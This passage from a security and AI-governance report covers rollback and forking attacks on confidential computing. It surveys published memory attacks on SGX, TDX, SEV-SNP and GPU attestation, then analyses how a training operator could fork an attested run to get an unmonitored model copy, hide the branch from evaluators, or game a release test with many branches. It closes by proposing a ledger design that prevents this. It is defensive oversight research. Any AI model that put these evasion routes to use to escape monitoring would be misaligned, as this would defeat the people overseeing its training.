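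A sound ledger still gives the PIN enclave some protection. If the operator restores only the enclave's memory, the enclave will try to record another guess at position 7, and endorsers that already hold a seventh guess will reject it. But an operator who can replay selected parts of memory might put the program into a state it would never reach in normal operation, perhaps one in which it skips the check.

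### Attacks published since 2024

The cost figures in this table come from the research teams, and all four attacks require someone to handle the machine or its memory:

| Attack | Date | Enclaves affected | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | SEV-SNP; minor leaks on SGX and TDX | About $10 | Broke SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and changed SGX memory |
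| WireTap | September 2025 | SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and other signing keys from AMD machines |

*BadRAM*, by De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, described an attack that made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, letting an attacker bypass the processor's access rules. The attacker needed access to a memory module only once. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, the attack also let the attacker replay encrypted data on SEV-SNP, but on SGX and TDX it revealed only patterns of writes to memory. AMD treated the attack as a vulnerability and joined Intel in checking for duplicate addresses when a machine starts.

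Battering RAM, by some of the same researchers, defeated that check. Between the memory and the motherboard, the team placed a small device, which behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses later. They told The Hacker News (2025) that this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory", so an operator rolling back a running enclave is a practical concern.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They exploit the fact that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches for long enough can work out the data. WireTap used a forged SGX report to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret from which the network derives its keys, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. TEE.fail extended the method to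 newer memory and to TDX. It extracted the processor key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, so a customer could not have prevented the attack by insisting on the latest patches.

TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which an operator already has. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in a report quoted by Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual employee's essay.

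Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. A ledger's endorsers also keep signing keys in memory. If the same method works on their code, an operator could steal the keys of endorsers already in service, without waiting for a chance to add forged endorsers.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and then extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An operator with these processors could therefore forge reports without opening a server or using special equipment.

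### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD say that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel decided not to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it took the same position in its announcement on TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), published on the same day as Battering RAM, offers no fix, and AMD gave the same answer on TEE.fail four weeks later.

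Intel recommends its stronger memory mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses. It has also told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so those processors will have the weakness for as long as they are in use. New processors could vary the encryption with every write, as the original SGX did, but Chuang and colleagues say doing this for very large memories needs further research.

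These statements are reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company and fears intruders in its software, but anyone who wants protection from the company itself is relying on a guarantee that the hardware's makers do not give.

### GPU attestation

TEE.fail also affects GPUs, which do most of the computing in AI systems. Some of NVIDIA's GPUs can attest that they are running in a protected mode. Intel offers a service that checks such a GPU together with the TDX machine that uses it. The service collects separate evidence for each, so the customer has to trust the TDX machine to present evidence from its own GPU.

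Chuang and colleagues used a forged TDX report to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They attacked an application for hosting programming notebooks and another for chatting with a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without enclave protection. Because the GPU report was genuine, the attack does not depend on stealing a key from a GPU. According to Wombatech (2025), NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from its threat model too.

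### Guarded sites and registers of known machines

Guards can keep an intruder with the right equipment away from a server. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. Its author adds that installing a device on a live server there would involve many people, any of whom might leave traces or talk. One reader objected that this amounts to trusting the big cloud companies. The author replied that the companies' control of the buildings at least keeps attackers away from the machines, but this does not help a customer who suspects the cloud company itself.

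A remote customer also needs to know that a machine stands in the guarded building. An ordinary attestation report does not show this, so several groups have proposed registers of known machines:

- **AMD's cloud keys.** AMD can issue a cloud provider with attestation keys of its own, so that a report shows which provider the machine belongs to.
- **Intel's ownership endorsements.** The owner signs a statement containing the processor's identifier, and the customer compares it with the identifier in the processor's certificate.
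- **TEE Anchor.** Sakurai's design works in a similar way on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware, and adds about five milliseconds to each check on Intel machines.
- **Data Center Execution Assurance.** This protocol combines evidence from the chip's manufacturer with evidence from the data centre's operator, as its designers explain in *Mind the Gap*. It relies on a TPM, and Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds.
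- **Proof of Cloud.** An alliance of organisations sends people to see where a machine is and records it in a shared register, which changes only by majority vote.

A register would stop an outsider who steals a key from a machine at home, because that machine is not on it. It also lets an organisation withdraw a compromised machine without waiting for the manufacturer. But Sakurai explicitly does not cover attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. An operator can register a server honestly, steal its key and keep presenting valid reports in its name. Proof of Cloud uses independent witnesses, but their visits do not show what the operator does to the machine afterwards.

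### Several manufacturers and several owners

A group could run its endorsers on processors from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not break them all. This would help against the attack on EPYC Milan, which is specific to AMD. It would help much less against an operator with physical access, since TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD machines.

Arm has designed a competing technology, but Sakurai found no production hardware for it in 2026. If a group of five uses only Intel and AMD processors, at least three members use processors from the same vendor. A flaw that lets the operator forge all three would defeat a quorum of three or four. To prevent this, all five endorsers would have to sign every receipt, and the service would stop whenever one of them failed.

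Giving the machines separate owners addresses the problem more directly, because the operator cannot tamper with a machine in someone else's building. The number of outside owners needed depends on the quorum. In a group of five with a quorum of three, two receipts may share only one endorser, so the operator must not control any of the five. If receipts need four signatures, an operator that owns two endorsers cannot fork the ledger, although it could stop the service by switching them off.

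Spreading copies among more owners makes a record harder to falsify but a secret easier to leak, as the Ritual employee's essay points out. One honest owner may be enough to expose a false history, but any dishonest owner can leak a secret that they all hold. Endorsers suit this arrangement because they hold no customer secrets, only their own signing keys. The owners do not need enclaves if customers trust enough of them to be honest, which is how transparency-log witnesses already work. Even then, enclaves make it harder for an intruder to corrupt an honest owner's machine.

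## Could a training operator fork a run to get an unmonitored copy of the weights?

An operator could probably fork an attested training run if the training program contacts its monitor only at startup. A second copy of the model would then run unmonitored inside enclaves. The operator still could not read the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, unless the program or the hardware had a further weakness. This is an inference from how the parts work, and nobody appears to have demonstrated such a fork publicly. The question has mattered more since September 2026, when Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

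A long training run regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the run's position in its data. If machines fail, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint. To fork the run, the operator starts a second group of enclaves from one of these checkpoints. We call this second group the branch.

### Who the operator is and what it gains

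The operator may be a developer who trains a model on its own machines and has agreed to let a monitor follow the training. Or it may be a host, such as a cloud company, that rents machines to a developer and must never read the weights. In the host's case, the model's owner does the monitoring. The operator's gain depends on the kind of copy it obtains:

| Kind of copy | Gain for a monitored developer | Gain for a host |
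|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checkpoint | None until it finds the key | None until it finds the key |
| Running copy under the same attested code | Can train or use the model unseen | Can use the model in ways its owner did not approve |
| Readable weights | Can train and run the model with any program | Has stolen the model |

A monitored developer needs a fork only if the weights normally stay inside enclaves. If the agreement lets it keep readable checkpoints, it can copy one to other machines and continue training there. As Shavit notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, anyone with a model's weights can copy them undetectably. The monitor would then have to track the developer's chips, and protection against forks would add little. The rest of this section therefore assumes checkpoints stay encrypted until the monitor agrees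 to release them.

The value of a running copy depends on which inputs the attested program accepts. An operator who supplies the training data can train the branch on material the monitor has never seen, perhaps to remove the model's refusals. If the program accepts only data that match a fixed list of hashes, the branch can do little more than repeat the main run. If the program also answers prompts, the operator can use the model without reading its weights.

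### What confidential hardware supports in late 2026

Confidential computing for training has recently expanded from one GPU to a server, and NVIDIA now offers it for a whole rack. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed the B200 GPU's confidential mode for one GPU at a time. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reported that the mode covered up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs and encrypted traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them.

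In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of the company Confidential.ai measured how much confidential mode slows training on one such server. Training steps were 11 to 13 per cent slower with numbers stored in two bytes each, and 24 per cent slower with one-byte numbers. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs accounted for all of the slowdown.

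A frontier training run needs thousands of GPUs, and the connections between servers are a bigger obstacle. In large clusters, network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this on the B200, so data must pass through the processors of both servers, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, so the slowdown there is unknown. They expect a new standard for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines to restore direct access, but the hardware they tested did not yet support it.

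NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs protected as a single security domain. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported in June that customers would receive the first systems in the autumn. These are the manufacturer's claims, and NVIDIA's July benchmarks tested an older system answering prompts. Even if the rack works as described, its attestation identifies the program it runs but does not show how many other racks run the same program.

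According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 for developers who run models on other companies' dedicated servers. NVIDIA says that the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This does not by itself help an outsider monitor the owner.

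Some training hardware may lack these features. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post in elsiejang1's personal newsletter, reports that Google's TPU chips do not yet support confidential computing and that Anthropic trains on TPUs and on chips from Amazon and NVIDIA. If so, a monitor that relied on attestation could miss a large part of a developer's computing power.

### Getting a checkpoint

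A branch can run unmonitored only if it has a checkpoint and the key to decrypt it, its program runs without a fresh response from the monitor, and the monitor cannot detect that two groups exist.

The operator stores the run's files, so it can nearly always get a checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists storage outside the enclave as unprotected by its design. The hardware should stop the operator from copying the memory of a running group, so a fork has to start from a saved checkpoint.

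A monitor could deny the operator a usable checkpoint by storing every checkpoint itself. The enclaves would send each one over a channel encrypted with a temporary key held only at the two ends, so a new group couldn't decrypt a copy made in transit. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is about 14 terabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit connection. The group could instead keep spare copies in its own enclaves' memory and write nothing to disk, but a complete power failure would then destroy the run. Leaving the files with the operator and controlling the key is usually more practical.

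### Getting the decryption key

If the hardware sealed each part of a checkpoint to one machine, a branch on other machines could not read it. But a large run has to replace broken machines, so it needs a key that can move from one machine to another. In NVIDIA's design, a key broker releases a model's key after an environment proves its integrity. A broker that checks only integrity will also give the key to a branch, because the branch runs the approved program in genuine enclaves.

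If a monitored developer runs the broker, the developer can approve the branch. If the broker runs in enclaves on the operator's machines, the operator can try to roll the broker back to a state from before it released the key. The operator might also get the key from the main group, if the group's members share it with any new machine that attests correctly.

The monitor or the model's owner can prevent this by running the broker on its own machines and releasing each checkpoint's key to only one group. Any later release would need approval. The drawback is that a run cannot restart after a crash while the broker is offline. Each restarted group should also encrypt its later checkpoints under a new key, so that an earlier group that is still running cannot read them.

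The operator does not need to request the key again if a running group of enclaves already holds it. Suppose the program lets that group reload an earlier checkpoint, as developers sometimes do when training goes badly. The operator could go back 500 steps, train on different data, save the result and then return to the main run. The broker would receive no new key request and so would not detect the fork. Controlling the key is therefore not enough without regular checks while the program runs.

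### Running without the monitor's answer

NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". After attestation, the operator can block all communication between the branch and the outside world. If the program sends reports to the monitor without waiting for replies, the operator can discard the reports and training continues.

A program that has to wait for a reply would stop if none came. Shavit proposes a similar mechanism for the chips themselves. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip, computes a hash of the weights in its memory and signs the hash. The chip sends it to a server that the monitor trusts and resumes only after the server acknowledges it. Shavit designed this to collect evidence about training, but it would also stop a branch that the operator had disconnected.

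He also allows chips in data centres with no outside connection to store the hashes locally. A branch there would keep running, and the monitor would learn of it only if an inspector later examined one of the chips that ran it.

The reply must include a fresh nonce from the group, and the program must ask for permission every time it starts. If it asked only after every 500 steps but saved a checkpoint every 250, the operator could restart the branch from each new checkpoint, and it would never run long enough to have to ask. If the program asks at the start and then every 500 steps, a branch can complete at most 500 steps after its last permission.

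A short interval limits how much unmonitored training the operator can do on a forked branch, but a monitor outage would then leave thousands of GPUs idle. A longer interval lets the run continue through longer outages but also allows the operator more unmonitored training.

### Hiding the second group

Even regular check-ins do not help if the monitor mistakes the branch for the main run. Suppose both groups load the same identity key from the checkpoint, and each asks for permission to run steps 10,001 to 10,500. The second request could look to the monitor like a repeat of the first after a lost message.

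The requests could include a hash of the current weights, which would soon differ between the groups. But small variations in hardware make even two honest repetitions of the same training gradually diverge, as Shavit notes, so the monitor would also see a different hash after a real crash and restart. A different hash shows that someone has run the same steps twice, which gives the monitor a reason to ask what happened to the first group.

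Each group has to create a new key when it starts, and the monitor has to authorize only one key at a time, so that the main run and the branch cannot both continue. The monitor also needs to protect its own record from rollback, or the operator could fork the monitor as well.

An evaluator who works in the developer's offices may see only one branch of a forked run, just as each user of a forked service sees only one branch. If the operator supplies the evaluator's dashboard, the operator can show a complete and accurate history of the main run without revealing the fork. To detect the fork, the evaluator would need an independent count of the enclave groups or the chips.

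### When a fork can lead to readable weights

A branch runs the same program as the main run, so it also encrypts everything it saves. Ten branches would give the operator ten sets of encrypted checkpoints. A fork alone therefore does not expose the weights, but it can help an operator exploit another weakness.

One such weakness is a release rule that depends on past events. Suppose the program releases readable weights once the model passes a safety test, and an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The operator starts 20 branches from the same checkpoint and runs the test once in each. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and the monitor learns only of the pass. The attack on the PIN limit works the same way. The monitor can prevent this by counting attempts itself and requiring its own signature on any release.

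If the key broker still accepts an earlier version of the training program with a known flaw, the operator can also run that version, let it obtain the key, and use the flaw to extract the key. Shavit discusses a related problem with chip firmware, where an owner could reinstall a genuine older version that does not record weights, or delay an update until shortly before an inspection. He suggests that chips should block such downgrades and attest in advance that they have installed the update.

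If the hardware's security is broken, an operator could get the weights without forking the run or exploiting a flaw in the program. It could use a stolen attestation key to forge an enclave, get the decryption key from the broker, and read the stored checkpoint. Even an encrypted copy is therefore valuable, because the operator can keep it until someone discovers a suitable attack. The owner can reduce this risk by destroying the keys of old checkpoints as soon as the run no longer needs them.

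### How many machines a branch needs

A branch has to fit the model into GPU memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Adam, a widely used optimizer, adds two running averages for each parameter, and training usually keeps a more precise copy of each weight. At four bytes each, these three values add 12 terabytes, for a total of 14. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, according to Asad and Grunseid, so a server with eight of them has about 1.46 terabytes.

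| Data in GPU memory | Total size | Eight-GPU servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only, for answering prompts | 2 TB | 2 |
| Weights and Adam state | 14 TB | 10 |
| The same plus gradients at two bytes each | 16 TB | 11 |

Training also has to store intermediate results, so a branch would realistically need at least a dozen servers. In the new rack systems, 72 GPUs, each with no more memory than a B200, would hold about 13 terabytes, so a branch would need one or two racks. It could start quickly, since ten servers could load 14 terabytes in under a minute even at the slower of the two rates that Asad and Grunseid report, if the storage system could supply the data that fast.

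The main run is far larger. Shavit projects that training a trillion-parameter model would take about 1.27 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A B200 carried out about 550 trillion operations a second in the confidential two-byte test. At that rate, finishing the run in 100 days would take about 26,700 GPUs, or more than 3,300 servers. Ten extra servers would add only 0.3 per cent, which the operator could easily pass off as spare machines.

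A branch of that size could change the finished model but could not repeat the run. At the same rate, ten servers would take about 33 days to do 0.1 per cent of the original training, 11 months to do 1 per cent and nine years to do 10 per cent. These figures assume that servers exchange data without delay, so real training would be slower. A small branch is therefore enough for limited further training, but a substantially more capable model would need a large share of the main cluster.

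The operator may not need extra machines. It could stop the main run for a day, blame a hardware fault and use the whole cluster for the branch. Under the assumptions above, that day would give the branch 1 per cent of the full training. A monitor would notice the pause but might accept the explanation, since large clusters often have faults.

If the operator obtained readable weights, it could run the model on much less hardware. At four bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Techzine describes a deskside NVIDIA machine with up to 748 gigabytes of memory that can run models of this size.

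### What work on verifying training covers

Published proposals for verifying AI training deal mainly with secret training runs and false records of known ones. In Shavit's proposal, which is among the most detailed, chips record hashes of their weights at random times, and the developer keeps a transcript of each run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that explains each hash. They then repeat selected parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust.

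Shavit considers a developer who disguises one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights of the last. He would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce from a short seed. This rule would also help against a branch, which starts from trained weights. If an inspector found a hash from the branch, the developer would have to produce a transcript with the same beginning as the main run's, and that shared beginning would reveal the fork.

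The inspector first has to find one of the branch's chips. If a branch uses *m* of a developer's *C* chips for *T* days, each chip records *f* hashes a day on average and inspectors examine *s* chips, Shavit's model gives the chance of detection as

1 − (1 − (*m*/*C*)(1 − e^(−*fT*)))ˢ.

Shavit estimates that inspecting 60 of a developer's 100,000 chips a year, or five a month, would give a 90 per cent chance of catching the full training of a trillion-parameter model. Five inspections a month would have only about a 0.4 per cent chance of catching a branch that uses 80 chips for a month, with a hash every ten days. Inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips a month to reach 90 per cent. Random inspections can therefore find a second full-sized run but are a poor way to find a small branch.

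*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways for a developer to prove which data produced a given set of weights. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, and the verifier tests for the model's slight overfitting to data it has just seen. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of false records. But a developer could report the main run truthfully and still have forked it. Shavit similarly argues that published transcripts would not prove that a company had trained no other models.

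Other proposals would add controls to the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of one such system, flexHEG. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), flexHEG would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that supervises every instruction and data transfer, but the devices are conceptual.

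*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses a control on the chip's network card and a way to form encrypted clusters. Such controls could make forking harder, because the chips in a branch have to exchange data constantly. If the supervising processors let each chip communicate only within one approved cluster, the operator could not assemble a second cluster unnoticed. The list of approved clusters would also need protection from rollback.

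Physical measurements could reveal a branch that the software hides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than 20 verification mechanisms, including analog sensors that measure how much work a chip does. A monitor could compare the total with the work reported for the main run. The monitor would still have to find out what the remaining chips were doing, and an operator might claim that they were answering customers' prompts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as one of the core difficulties of verification: classifying what chips are doing when their owner may be trying to deceive the monitor.

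Researchers have demonstrated only parts of the attack, and only on other systems. For example, they have cloned a Phala enclave and attacked NVIDIA's attestation with TEE.fail. The review of 72 SGX applications did not look for copies hidden from a monitor. In the closest practical case, PALÆMON enforced a limit on trained models that a client could otherwise have evaded by restoring old files.

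## How could a training run be held to a single history?

A monitor could hold a training run to a single history by recording every checkpoint in a ledger that the operator cannot rewrite, and by giving decryption keys only to the group of enclaves listed in the ledger as current. But honest engineers also go back to old checkpoints to undo a bad stretch of training, and a rule that refused all old state would prevent them from doing so.

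### How often honest runs go back

Meta's Llama 3 training run in 2024 used 16,384 GPUs and was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the interruptions. Because the GPUs work in lockstep, a single failure can halt the whole job, which then resumes from its latest checkpoint (*MoFa*, 2025). *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the chance that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs breaks down within three hours at 91 per cent, counting GPU failures alone.

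Engineers sometimes restart from further back. They may discard the latest steps if there is a sudden jump in the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, and resume from before the jump. Google's engineers saw roughly 20 such spikes while training PaLM, an earlier language model. They went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of data that had triggered the spike, according to *COPUS* (2026). But skipping data may not end the spikes. They returned later in experiments described in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), so a run may have to go back more than once.

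*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives unusually full figures on rollbacks during the training of a 375-billion-parameter model. The developers normally responded to a loss spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times they chose an earlier one, once going back 4,217 steps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Resuming from step 199,500 did not stop the spikes, but returning to step 196,000 did. In the first phase of training, 184 spike episodes occurred on branches that the developers later discarded, compared with 83 on the path that led to the finished model.

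An honest operator may also have to resume from an earlier checkpoint, which looks the same to an outsider as a rollback attack. The developers of a 120-billion-parameter model had trained to step 3,009 but resumed from step 2,909 because an error had corrupted the later file (*Reversible Foundations* (2026)).

About 4.5 per cent of the steps computed for Google's Gemini 2.5 were replays or rollbacks for debugging, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). By the estimate in the previous section, ten extra servers could do 0.1 per cent of a large run's training in about a month. Honest repetition on Gemini's scale is 45 times as much, so a monitor that measures only a developer's total computing could easily miss a small branch.

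### Recording a return as a new step

Software companies have a similar problem when a new release fails and they need to reinstall the previous one. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents Rebound, a system that allows authorised returns to an old state while blocking rollback attacks.

A separate log of approved versions is not enough. Suppose an administrator wants to undo a faulty release and asks the storage service for the list of earlier releases. The operator can supply an old copy of the list with its genuine seal. The list may still include a version that the company has since withdrawn because of a security flaw, and the administrator may then install that version.

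Rebound therefore puts the history and the decisions about it under the same protection as the current state. A trusted program called the reference monitor handles every change. It maintains a catalogue of versions, a register of named snapshots and an audit log, each summarised by the root of a Merkle tree. It combines the three roots into one,

*R* = Hash(*H*ᵥ ‖ *H*ₛ ‖ *H*ₗ),

and seals *R* together with the current value of a monotonic counter. Suppose a program is at version 12 and an administrator wants to return to version 9:

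1. The reference monitor records the request in the audit log, with the administrator's identity and reason.
2. It checks that company policy allows the return and that nobody has withdrawn version 9.
3. It checks the hash of version 9 against the current *R*, so an old catalogue will not pass.
4. It creates version 13, which has the same content as version 9 and a pointer back to it.
5. It seals the new root with the counter value 13.

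Version 9 with its original seal still fails the usual counter check. To withdraw a version, the reference monitor adds an entry forbidding its use and leaves the old entry in place. An auditor can later see that the version existed and when the company withdrew it.

Burke and colleagues tested Rebound with GitLab, a common tool for building and releasing software, on AMD's confidential virtual machines. Building and deploying the SQLite database took 220 seconds without Rebound and about 230 with it. Returning to an earlier release took about 20 seconds, and Rebound added less than one second of that. Once the record covered about 100 releases of 25 files each, an operation on one file took between half a second and a second. Burke and colleagues attribute much of this delay to the transparency-log library they used.

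Rebound needs a counter that the operator cannot reset, and finding one on today's cloud machines is difficult. Its threat model covers an operator who tampers with storage and delays or crashes programs, but it does not mention a second copy of the reference monitor. Burke and colleagues call their security analysis of Rebound informal, although an online abstract of their paper, *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, mentions formal proofs.

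An authorised insider can still order a harmful return to an earlier state but cannot hide it. The developer of a monitored training run should therefore not be the only party who can approve a return. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three approvals for destructive commands but leave such rules to future work.

### How Google limits repeated training

Google already runs a training service that restricts which saved states a program may resume from, and uses it to train language models for Gboard, the Android keyboard. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the service's architecture. Phones encrypt their training data before uploading it, and only approved programs in enclaves can decrypt it. These programs add random noise to the results they release, so the results reveal little about any one person.

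An operator who could repeat a release would weaken this protection, because each repetition would contain fresh noise and averaging the results would gradually remove it. The average of 100 independent releases has a tenth of the noise of one. Eichner and colleagues name rollback and forking as two ways to repeat a release. To prevent this, the system has to keep a reliable record of how often a program has used the data.

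*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a key service that runs in a group of enclaves, which use the Raft protocol and hold everything in memory. The service keeps the decryption keys and the record of use in the same database. An operator who restarts the whole group to erase the record therefore also destroys the keys, and the uploaded data becomes unreadable.

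*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training program that saves its state after every round and releases a readable model every ten rounds. The key service records which saved state belongs to each release in the same indivisible step as the release itself. If the program crashes during round 206, a new instance may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It may not resume from the state saved after round 199, because it would then release the model for round 200 a second time.

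Cheu and colleagues let programs run and produce encrypted output without updating the record, and require an update only before something readable leaves the enclaves. This allows a short fork, because the operator could start two copies from round 205. Only one should be able to release a model for round 210, because the record will have changed by the time the other tries. Google aims to protect its users' data, and a copy that releases nothing does them no harm. But a monitor trying to prevent unseen training has to control when the program runs as well as what it releases.

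The service is in use, but on a small scale. One English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the model it was tested against. The models have had up to 10 million parameters, so a model with a trillion would be 100,000 times larger. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need GPUs and faster communication between the enclaves. The design also does not cover physical attacks, and Google runs the key service, so users depend on the hardware to protect them from Google.

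Eichner and colleagues consider ElephantDP the closest earlier system. It limits how many noisy queries an analyst can run on private data and uses Narrator to protect its record from rollback.

### A record for training runs

The following design combines Rebound's treatment of returns and Google's control of keys with a ledger and expiring permissions. Nobody appears to have built or tested the whole design.

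The monitor holds the decryption keys on its own machines. The ledger runs on endorsers or witnesses that the operator does not control. If only one monitor follows the run and can protect its own database, that database could serve as the ledger. A separate ledger is useful when several monitors need to rely on the same record, or when someone might roll back the monitor's database.

The training program runs in many enclaves, and one of them, the root, speaks for the group. Suppose the group trains for 100 steps at a time, which takes ten minutes. A new group starts as follows:

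1. The root creates a key pair, keeps the private key only in memory, and sends the monitor its attestation, its public key and a fresh nonce.
2. The monitor reads the latest ledger entry. It adds an entry that names the new group's public key and the checkpoint from which the group will start. Any earlier group loses its standing at this point.
3. The monitor sends the key for that checkpoint, encrypted so that only the new group can read it. It also sends a signed permission for the next 100 steps, which includes the nonce and a hash of the training data for those steps.
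4. After 100 steps, the group saves a checkpoint under a new encryption key supplied by the monitor. It adds the checkpoint's hash to the ledger, along with the position of its parent, the entry from which this stretch of training started.
5. The root sends another nonce and asks for the next permission. The monitor grants it only if the ledger still names this group and contains the new checkpoint.

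A rewind is a new entry that names an older checkpoint. In this example, the loss jumps at around step 10,200 and the engineers return to step 10,000:

| Position in ledger | Entry | Training step | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Checkpoint | 10,000 | 40 |
| 42 | Checkpoint | 10,100 | 41 |
| 43 | Checkpoint | 10,200 | 42 |
| 44 | Rewind after a loss spike | 10,000 | 41 |
| 45 | Checkpoint | 10,100 | 44 |

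The ledger contains two checkpoints for step 10,100, with different positions and parents. Because the ledger only grows, even when the model goes back to an earlier state, the monitor can see the discarded branch, including which data it used and how long it ran.

Every rewind has to start a new group, since the monitor would not detect a reload within a running one. Very short repetitions need an exception. Gemini's training system, for instance, immediately repeated any step with suspicious results to check for hardware errors, which happened in about 0.25 per cent of steps. The program can allow this if it counts the repeated steps towards the 100.

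A monitor could approve most restarts automatically. At Llama 3's rate, it would receive about eight requests a day, at any hour, nearly all to restart from the latest checkpoint. K2-Horizon's developers left deeper rewinds to an engineer, and a monitor could likewise refer these to a person for review, since forty reviews over a whole run would be manageable.

### Three attacks on the record

In a stale restart, the operator claims a power failure after position 43 and gives a new group the files from position 41. The group cannot decrypt them, because the monitor releases only the key for the latest checkpoint. The operator can instead ask for a rewind to position 41, perhaps by claiming that the later files are corrupt. The monitor may be unable to disprove this, but the rewind appears in the ledger and the previous group loses its standing. The operator then has a branch, but the monitor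 knows about it, and returning to position 43 requires another ledger entry.

To clone the group, the operator leaves it running, starts a second one from position 43 and tells the monitor that the first has crashed. The monitor does not need to check whether this is true. It adds an entry for the second group, and from then on it renews only that group's permissions. The first group can finish its current 100 steps and then has to stop. The monitor will not release the key for anything the first group has saved in the meantime. The operator cannot pass the second group's permission to the first, because it contains a nonce the first group never sent.

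The operator could also split a running cluster by cutting the network between its two halves. Each half may hold a complete copy of the weights, since large runs often train several copies in parallel. The half with the root continues. The other half lacks the private key needed to request a new permission, so it must stop when the current one runs out, provided every enclave checks the permission itself. If the enclaves in that half choose a new root, the new root will have a new key, and the monitor will treat them as a new group. The monitor can then let either half continue, but not both.

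### What the record would cost

An update to Nimble takes about 40 milliseconds with replicated storage. If training stopped for that long every ten minutes, the delay would be

0.04 / 600 ≈ 0.007 per cent

of the running time. A run as long as Llama 3's would make 7,776 entries and lose about five minutes in 54 days. Even a ledger that took a full second, like Rebound's slowest operations on a single file, would cost only 0.17 per cent. The group could avoid most of the wait by asking for its next permission early and training while the answer is on its way.

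Saving a checkpoint slows training much more than recording it in the ledger does. Writing 14 terabytes every ten minutes requires about 23 gigabytes a second, or about 7 megabytes a second for each of the 3,300 servers in the earlier example. Each server could hash its own 4 gigabytes in parallel. The training system described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lost 0.71 per cent of its efficiency to checkpoints, about a hundred times as much as the ledger entries would take. A developer who saves less often could lengthen the interval or record some permissions without a checkpoint.

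The monitor's approval should also add little time to a restart, which is already slow. According to *FFTrainer*, setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds.

The larger risk is an outage. If the monitor or the ledger were unavailable for an hour after the last permission ran out, a 54-day run would lose 0.08 per cent of its time, more than ten times what it would lose to all its ledger entries. The monitor would therefore need several machines and staff on call, which would probably cost more than the delay to training.

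### What the record would miss

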